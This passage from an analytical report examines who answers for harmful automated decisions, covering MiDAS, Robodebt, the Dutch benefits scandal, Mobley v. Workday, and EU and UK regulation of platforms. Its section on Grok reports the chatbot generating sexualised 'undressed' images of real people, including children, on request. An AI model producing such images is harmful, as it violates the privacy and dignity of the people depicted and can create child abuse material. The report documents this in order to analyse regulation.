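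Under SCHUFA, a scoring company cannot point to its customer as the only decider, and under the Uber ruling, nor can an employer or platform point to an employee who merely confirms the result. Both rulings let people claim an explanation from the organisation that has it, though getting it can take longer. Eurofound records that in October 2023 the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply.

### When review improves decisions

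The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate, some with real-time support from an algorithm. That support reduced hospital admissions of children for injuries by 21%. The workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk, but they didn't follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers and the algorithm together would do better on both efficiency and equity than the algorithm alone.

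This is stronger evidence than a laboratory exercise, because real workers made decisions with real consequences and the researchers measured harm to children rather than agreement with a score. But it comes from a single partner agency and a research programme on risk modelling in human services. The algorithm also helped workers choose where to look, whereas the invented welfare system imposes a penalty that workers then have to undo.

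Reviewers are also more useful if they know something the software doesn't. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study in which a minority of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A model given additional information predicted those judges' decisions better, but predicted the less successful judges' decisions worse. One plausible explanation is that the better judges noticed relevant facts the algorithm lacked, while the others responded to facts that didn't matter. If so, a caseworker has little to add if they see only the score and the data behind it, but may have a lot to add if they can call the claimant.

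*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight first as a problem of organisation and then as one of screen design. Reviewers have to know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases in which it is known to be wrong. When they make a decision, they need to see how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. They must also be able to override it without harming their careers, particularly where managers measure how many cases each person completes. Cigna's process, as ProPublica described it, gave doctors too little time, too little information and poor incentives. They formally had the power to approve a claim, but they didn't see the patient's records and received a monthly score for speed.

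Even with better working conditions, reviewers would have power only over individual cases. A diligent caseworker in the welfare agency can restore payments to people whom the software wrongly flagged, but can't reduce the number of flags or change the threshold, and never sees the claims that the software passed. Suppose 30 caseworkers each notice that flagged people with several short jobs keep turning out to be honest. Unless somebody collects those findings and can make the vendor act on them, the caseworkers will keep correcting the same mistake, and their review won't control the system.

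Financial regulators have begun to question reliance on individual reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. This approach suits systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, too many for a person to usefully check each one. It also places responsibility on the firm, which, unlike most reviewers, can change the software, its supplier or the number of staff. But overall accountability won't stop a bad update unless the firm notices it in time.

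## Who answers for the harm when an automated decision is wrong?

When software wrongly accuses someone of fraud or screens them out of a job, years usually pass before a court or public inquiry considers who should answer for it. Several such cases now have a detailed record, and in each we can ask who made the harmful choice, who held the evidence, who faced a lawsuit or punishment, and who paid.

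### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million system developed with private contractors. MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies and could take a case from suspicion to debt collection without human involvement. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a flag generated a questionnaire, a "logic tree" of fixed rules produced a decision, and the system then collected the money, partly by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Claimants were found to have committed fraud if they failed to return the questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers.

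MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of the findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It reviewed 22,000, according to a summary of the federal appeals ruling in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), so about 20,500 were wrong. MiDAS was right in 7% of the reviewed cases, compared with 14% of flags under even the looser threshold in the invented welfare agency. Nobody had to investigate a MiDAS flag before it became a finding.

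The 93% figure covers decisions made by the computer, as the Associated Press (2017) noted. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later began checking another 28,000 cases. It reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. Since the two reviews covered different cases, the lower rate doesn't mean the software had improved.

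In 72% of those reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't, so some reversals mean only that the agency couldn't prove fraud.

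The agency made most of the important choices. It wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, and its staff drafted the questionnaires and notices. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the agency's director had the final say over forms and changes to the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the record which director received his advice.

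The agency could also stop the system. Around August 2015, 22 months after the launch, its director ordered the automatic fraud decisions switched off because staff had warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The feature was already off when the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, told the agency in September that an automated system may not make such decisions. The department formally found a violation in November.

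Claimants had much less information. According to the 2019 appeal summary, most learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, and the agency didn't answer calls. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* carried a Detroit Free Press investigation into a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, which meant the system often accused people on incomplete information. The newspaper had to use freedom of information law to get the records.

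### What the courts did about MiDAS

Claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let them proceed with their main claim, that the agency had taken their property without due process (adequate notice and a chance to be heard). But the district court later refused to let them sue as a class, and in the end four individual claims remained.

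Those four people had received notices and had a right to appeal before the agency took any money from them. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that no clearly established law forbade that procedure. The last two officials in the case therefore had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they break clearly established law. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional.

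Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, remained in the case. They had argued that the claimants suffered no injury, that the contractors hadn't caused any injury, and that private companies couldn't be sued for violating constitutional rights. They also argued that three claimants no longer owned their claims because they had gone bankrupt. In March 2021, the district judge rejected these arguments for every claimant except one, who had suffered no constitutional injury. He let the case continue because he found enough evidence that the contractors had contributed to the harm, and he later refused to reconsider, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*.

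The contractors thus remained defendants longer than any official, though no court had found them liable by June 2023. The state paid the compensation. In a separate case in 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating the state constitution, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### When governments run the system themselves

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging mistake without a vendor in charge. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and claimed roughly A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government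 stopped relying on averaging in November 2019 and conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

In 2023 a royal commission, an inquiry that could compel documents and testimony, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method might not fit the legislation. The government refunded more than A$700 million, paid A$112 million to settle a class action and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. In 2024 an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but those who had already left could no longer be demoted or dismissed.

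In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Families who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should check. The model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and the officials weren't told why it had selected an application.

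The software was only part of the cause. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority interpreted it harshly, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers set it aside. After a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, after which Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality, but this only moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and the total cost runs to billions of euros.

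These governments had control of their systems. They owned the rules, could read them, and could have stopped at any time. They had also been warned, because a lawyer inside the government had objected in Australia, in the Netherlands and, by Geskey's account, in Michigan. But none of those lawyers reported to a forum that could make the agency respond. Public control of a system therefore doesn't guarantee accountability, and vendors can't be the whole explanation when it is missing.

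Public control made it easier to find out what had happened. The royal commission and the Dutch parliament could demand internal memos and question the people who wrote them. If a vendor's lawyer had written the warning, the vendor might have kept it confidential unless a court ordered its release.

### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination by that software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

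American discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). If employers hand over a traditional task such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable as their agent, whether it uses people or software.

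Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

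The theory doesn't cover every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to reject every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had also argued that Workday could be an agent, according to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*.

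Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The main remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody meant it to.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday. Workday objected that its customers can switch its AI features on or off, or ignore them. Judge Lin replied that all these applicants shared the question of whether the recommendations disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave to the scores. Workday could challenge the preliminary certification once both sides had gathered evidence.

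In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that Workday's software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

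More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

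Some of Workday's evidence weakens the applicants' case. The applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features, but also from nearly 500 that hadn't. A rejection through Workday's platform is therefore weak evidence that its AI was involved. These counts don't show that the software had no effect, because that would require comparing how often similar applicants were rejected with and without it. Workday also says that the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, and that the applicants' own expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. To measure an effect on people over 40, an expert would have to estimate ages from something else, such as graduation years.

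### Legal duty and technical evidence

Workday and its customers can find out which features were on, but a rejected applicant usually can't. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, separates two questions that people conflate in such disputes. One is which organisation had the legal duty, and the other is whether anybody can reconstruct how the decision was made. EU law is becoming clearer about who has the duty, but the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence.

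Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but it may not record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing. In the invented welfare agency, the log might show a claimant's payslips as the input and a score of 74 as the output. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the agency can't tell whether the old version would have scored the same claim at 69, below the threshold of 70.

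| Case | Who made the harmful choice | Who could reconstruct it | Who faced action | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mainly agency officials; the contractors' part is disputed | Agency and contractors | Officials, contractors and the state | The state |
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | The department | The government and some officials | The state |
| Dutch benefits | Parliament, the tax authority and the courts | The tax authority | The cabinet and the tax authority | The state |
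| Workday | Disputed between vendor and employers | Workday and its customers | Workday | Nobody yet |

Piernot's distinction fits the Workday case much better than the government ones. The Australian department and the Dutch tax authority had a duty to give people a proper explanation and most of the evidence they needed to do it, but they still failed. Access to the evidence allows an organisation to answer honestly, but someone also has to be able to demand that answer.

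### Why responsibility misses its target

The "problem of many hands", which Bovens described within government, gets harder when several companies are involved. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that most proposals for accountable algorithms look at one organisation at a time. Modern software combines services that several companies continue to control after the sale. One company might collect the data, another analyse it and a third turn the analysis into a decision. The chain can differ from case to case, for example if a particular result sends a file to an extra service.

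Each company in the supply chain can usually see only its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps one step further, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Because developers don't know every use and customers don't know the model, in many chains no single company can carry out the risk assessment that the law calls for. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. The MiDAS litigation was a simpler case, with one agency and a few contractors, yet the parties still spent years arguing about who had caused the harm.

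Contracts can then shift the cost of a mistake away from the company that could have prevented it. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer most customers non-negotiable standard terms. Under these terms, the providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service but disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. Some jurisdictions may refuse to enforce such disclaimers, but a customer has to go to court to find out whether a particular one is enforceable.

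Suppose the update at the welfare agency wrongly stops payments to 1,200 honest people, causing each €1,000 of harm, €1.2 million in total. The contract caps the vendor's liability at €600,000. Tests costing €700,000 would have caught the fault. They would have saved €500,000 overall, but the vendor would have to spend €700,000 to avoid paying €600,000. The agency bears the rest of the loss, so it would gain by contributing €200,000 towards the tests, but it won't offer to if it doesn't foresee the risk.

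Trade secrets cause the most trouble early in a lawsuit. A judge can order a company to disclose documents and restrict who may read them, but normally only after the claimant has described a plausible case. An applicant therefore has to explain how secret software discriminated before seeing any evidence of how it works. Mobley got past this stage by citing how many rejections he received and when they arrived. Someone with two rejections, both sent during office hours, would have had much less to show a judge.

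Blame can also fall on the human operator of an automated system, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who according to investigators had been watching a television programme on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds.

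Elish's idea only partly fits the benefits cases. The lawsuits and inquiries mostly targeted senior officials, contractors and governments rather than caseworkers. MiDAS could make a finding without a caseworker, and the nearest human was then the claimant, whom the system treated as a fraudster for not answering a questionnaire. Robodebt similarly relied on the people it accused to find the mistake. When an agency removes its staff from a decision, the public can be the first to bear the effects of errors.

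### Should the deployer be liable?

The simplest rule would make the deployer liable for every decision. People who are denied a payment or a job know which agency or employer denied it, and they shouldn't have to work out which companies supplied the software before they can complain. The deployer chose the software, benefits from it and knows how it is used. Workday makes a similar argument, saying that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that their recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

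American law already holds employers responsible for tools they buy. An employment lawyer quoted by Sellers said the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had made this "very clear". An employer that has to pay can try to recover the money from its vendor. The threat of liability can also make buyers demand better terms, as British financial firms have done under pressure from their regulator.

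Most buyers don't have that bargaining power, and those on standard terms may recover little. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a law aimed at customers can shield the companies that control the technology. They were writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act. Under that draft, a customer that used a general service for a new purpose could have taken on training and testing duties that it had no means of carrying out. They expected some customers to pretend they had complied. The final Act gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties, which answers part of this criticism.

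Holding only deployers liable can also hide a pattern. If Mobley had to sue each employer separately, he would need more than 100 cases, each about a single rejection that could have many innocent explanations. Lin compared his record to 100 qualified applicants who are all rejected by the same employer. Only someone who can look across employers would notice that pattern, and the vendor is best placed to do so.

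The law could accept these arguments and still hold deployers liable. Lin's theory makes the vendor liable as well as the employer, roughly as the SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as a decision without freeing the lender that used it. A vendor could be liable for a flaw that affects all its customers, and an employer for the settings it chose and the people it rejected. Courts would still have to separate the vendor's responsibility from the employer's, which is slow and expensive, and vendors would probably charge more to cover the risk. Liability bills could settle some of these questions in advance.

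The case for making only the deployer liable is weakest when the deployer is a public agency. A bank that pays for a supplier's mistake loses profit, so its managers have a reason to choose suppliers more carefully. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, taxpayers, including some of the people the systems had wrongly accused, funded the compensation.

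## How far can regulators direct the automated decisions of online platforms?

The companies behind X, TikTok and Facebook mostly build and run their own decision software, so a regulator knows which company to contact about a problem. The judges in the MiDAS case, by contrast, had to work out which of several suppliers was responsible. European and British law also let regulators fine a platform company a share of its worldwide revenue. If public bodies can direct any company's running software, we would expect them to be able to direct the software of these companies.

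### What platforms decide automatically

Ranking software chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees first. Suppose a platform gives a post one point for every minute it expects a user to watch and five points for every comment it expects. Post A is expected to hold the user for two minutes and has a 10% chance of a comment, so it scores 2.5. Post B is expected to hold the user for one minute and has a 25% chance of a comment, so it scores 2.25. If an engineer raises the value of a comment to ten points, B moves ahead of A, with 3.5 points to 3. Posts that draw comments, including those that start arguments, then reach more people, even though the platform has not removed anything or notified anyone.

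Other software looks for posts that break the platform's rules, and labels or removes them. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). That comes to about 145,000 automatic labels a day. Similar software suspends accounts that behave like spammers or fraudsters.

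Platforms with a built-in AI model also decide what the model will produce. X has integrated Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok can create and edit images when users ask it to in a post.

An engineer can change a ranking weight, a removal threshold or a chatbot's filter within hours, and restore a suspended account in minutes. Retraining the underlying model takes days to months. These are rough estimates, and a careful company would test a change before releasing it to everyone.

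### What the law lets regulators do

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules cover services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, and the European Commission enforces these rules directly. Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that these services must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from their design or use, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. In August 2026 the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, which it classified as a search engine.

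If the Commission suspects a breach, it can request information and open a formal investigation. It can then interview staff, carry out inspections and impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until a final decision. Once the Commission opens a case, national regulators can no longer pursue the same suspected breach, according to a Commission announcement carried by IT-Online.

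The Commission next issues preliminary findings, and the company can read the case file and reply. In its final decision, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices. The company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision.

Enforcement continues after a fine. After the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, the company had three months to submit a plan for fixing the breach. A board of national regulators then had one month to give an opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A company that still fails to comply may face repeated penalty payments.

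The UK's Online Safety Act gives similar powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Platforms must assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and take proportionate steps against them. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator gathers evidence, issues a provisional notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the law, and considers the company's response before making a final decision. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

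These results apply the test from the welfare example, which asks whether an actor can see, change and stop a system in time. The times are estimates based on the cases below.

| Power | See | Change | Stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report and audit | Mostly what the platform chose to assess | Nothing directly | Nothing | Up to a year |
| Information request | What the regulator knows to ask for | Nothing directly | Nothing | Days to months |
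| EU interim measures | Nothing new | A temporary fix, which the platform carries out | A feature, if the platform obeys | Weeks, at best |
| Final decision | The evidence in the case file | Practices, through the platform's own plan | An unlawful practice, if the platform obeys | One to three years |
| Court order | Nothing new | Nothing directly | The whole service | Depends on the court |

No regulator can directly adjust a platform's ranking weights or filters. Regulators depend on the platform's engineers to carry out every order except court orders to other companies, such as orders to block the site. Blocking a site cuts off all its lawful posts along with the unlawful ones.

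### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs on request. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that people wore "minimal attire" in 53% of the images the group examined, and that 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

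| Date | X | Regulators and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Grok produces sexualised images of real people | |
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom asks X for an explanation |
| 9 January | Replies by Ofcom's deadline | |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | Limits image tools to paying subscribers, then says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people | Authorities in Britain, Ireland, France and India demand answers; the Commission orders X to keep its Grok records |
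| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | | Ofcom explains the Online Safety Act's limits for chatbots |
| By 14 October | Fixes gaps in its age checks | Ofcom narrows its case but has issued no provisional notice |
| Early December | | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect; the Commission's case remains open |

X announced its block within ten days of Ofcom's first contact and three days after Ofcom opened its case, as Ofcom (2026) recorded in an update on 15 January. Nine months later, Ofcom had still not decided whether it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. The Commission opened its own case 11 days after the announcement and had not finished it more than ten months later.

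X was also slow to act. Three weeks passed between the first images in the AI Forensics study and the block, although a filter can take only hours to install. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The delay was therefore probably due more to the company's priorities than to technical difficulty.

X changed Grok before Ofcom or the Commission had reached a decision on it, so the change wasn't a response to a ruling from either. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) links it to criticism from the British government and campaigners. X also faced the threat of a fine or even a ban, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days before X's announcement. These pressures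 coincided, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But X said Grok would stop "undressing" people in places where this is illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the change to those places, so legal risk probably mattered too.

Ofcom's influence is easier to identify in a smaller part of the case. While examining evidence it had obtained with its formal powers, it found that some account holders could view pornography on X without proving they were adults. It raised the problem, and X immediately made changes. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to children without making any findings. In this instance, the power to obtain evidence led to a change without a fine or even a provisional notice. However, the change was a small burden for X, which also benefited from a narrower investigation.

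Risk reports were less useful. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the service. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI can make intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir note that it mostly treats these images as made elsewhere.

When the Commission opened its case, it required X to produce a separate risk report on Grok, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The Commission could have learned much more from such a report before X released the image tools.

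The Online Safety Act also has limits in covering AI chatbots, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. The duties in the X case apply to services on which people encounter what other users post. A chatbot that shows an image only to the person who asked for it may fall outside those duties, even if that person then shares it elsewhere. The EU's new ban targets the tools themselves. Vergnolle questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, since the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risks from its service.

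### Why regulators depend on platforms

Lisa-Maria Neudert's Oxford thesis, *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants* (2025), offers an explanation for these difficulties. It compares how Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States regulated platforms between 2016 and 2025. Neudert conducted 93 interviews with people close to the process, analysed 103 policy documents, and used process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of events to work out what led to a decision.

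Neudert argues that a regulator's power depends on information, legal authority, money and organised expertise. States have the legal authority, but platforms often have more of the other three. In the Grok case, Ofcom could demand documents, but X's engineers knew which documents existed and how the image filter worked.

The three countries dealt with this imbalance differently. German politicians thought platforms were doing too little about illegal speech, so they passed a law requiring them to enforce the country's speech rules. In Britain, a shortage of resources slowed the development of regulation and created a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The state filled the gaps by bringing the platforms' own resources into the formal system. In the United States, Neudert found that state and corporate power had become entangled in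 a fragmented federal system, weakening the government's ability to regulate.

Her general finding is that states rely on platforms' resources and involvement, and keep power over platforms only where the rules are clear and the state can enforce them. X's response to the Grok scandal fits the condition of clear rules fairly well, because X tied its restriction to places where such images are illegal. A duty to make a video feed less harmful is much vaguer, and officials and engineers could disagree for years about, for example, how many sad videos in a row are too many.

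Interviews and policy documents can show how officials and companies negotiated, but not how much difference an extra hundred engineers at Ofcom would make. The thesis also covers national governments rather than the European Commission, and mostly predates the large fines under the Digital Services Act. A regulator that relies on a company's information may still be able to check it against other sources. Tax offices, for example, can compare companies' accounts with bank records. The Commission has similarly checked answers from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, against outside evidence and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria.

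### Fines, commitments and appeals

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after a two-year investigation. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive lacked important information and that researchers couldn't get proper access to public data. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for basing its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In July it fined AliExpress, another shopping platform, €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods, the largest DSA penalty up to then. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, according to Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026).

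These three fines total €870 million, but none required a platform to rank posts in a particular way. The changes they led to also took time. The Commission accepted X's corrective measures in July 2026, seven months after the fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). It accepted Temu's plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must analyse the risks on its own platform and examine whether its recommendations help illegal goods to spread. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so the first results are due about nine months after the fine and more than two years after the faulty risk assessment.

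Regulators can use binding commitments to change what a platform does without fining it. In December 2025 TikTok promised to show complete advertisements in its public archive and to update the archive within 24 hours. Eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the promise is binding and that TikTok had up to 12 months to carry out its parts. The promise can be enforced because an outsider can place an advertisement and check when it appears in the archive, but a clear record of advertisements doesn't change which ones people see.

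The Commission made its most direct challenge to ranking on 6 November 2026, when it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed can lead users into "rabbit holes", in which watching one video about sadness or body image brings up more of the same. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission found that the company had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. TikTok can still contest the findings.

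Ranking software can change while the European Commission is investigating it. The Commission began examining X's recommendation system in December 2023. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). X didn't need the Commission's approval to make the switch, so investigators had a new system to understand as well as the old one.

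Progress has also been slow on scam advertisements. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that the company had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from these advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of them had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged across its first four annual reports. A decision in 2027 could still protect users from future scams, but it would come too late for people who have already lost their savings.

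Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. X has asked the General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission says it is ready to defend the fine. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando lost challenges to their inclusion among the largest platforms, and both have appealed. Peers records that Amazon at first won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. So far the courts have mostly supported the Commission in these disputes over who must obey the strictest rules, but these rulings are weak evidence of whether they will support an order to redesign a feed.

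Audits have exposed disagreements without settling them. Pornhub refused for another year to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit gave the Commission evidence, but the auditor could not make Pornhub change anything. This limit matters whenever a company presents an audit as proof of control.

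### The danger of live state control

Slow procedure has benefits as well as drawbacks, because regulators can misunderstand a system and a hasty order can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a platform carries 10 million lawful posts a day and its software wrongly removes 0.1% of them, or 10,000. A regulator orders it to catch more illegal content, and the platform lowers its removal threshold. If the error rate rises to 1%, the software will remove another 90,000 lawful posts every day. Because the company has the right to see the evidence and reply, it can point this out before the order takes effect.

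A regulator with live control over ranking would be more dangerous. In the example of the two posts, changing the value of a comment reversed their order. An official could make a similar change before an election so that criticism of the government is harder to find. No posts would be removed, so their authors would have nothing to appeal. The DSA's systemic risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase broad enough for an official to justify many such changes. A platform's independence can check the state's power, as can a supplier's refusal to do certain military work.

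Musk and Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, argued during the Grok scandal that banning X in Britain would be an attack on free speech. This is a good argument against blocking the whole site, because millions of people use it for lawful speech. The law partly reflects this concern, since British courts can order a block only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm, and Peers describes the DSA's threshold for a ban as very high. The argument is much weaker against a filter that stops Grok from undressing people in images without their consent, because their critics could still write whatever they like about them.

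Platforms don't have to follow the procedures that restrain regulators. Musk's company could change X's ranking overnight for political reasons, and users might never find out. Concern about political manipulation is therefore a reason to keep officials from controlling ranking, but it doesn't mean ranking is safe under a platform owner's control.

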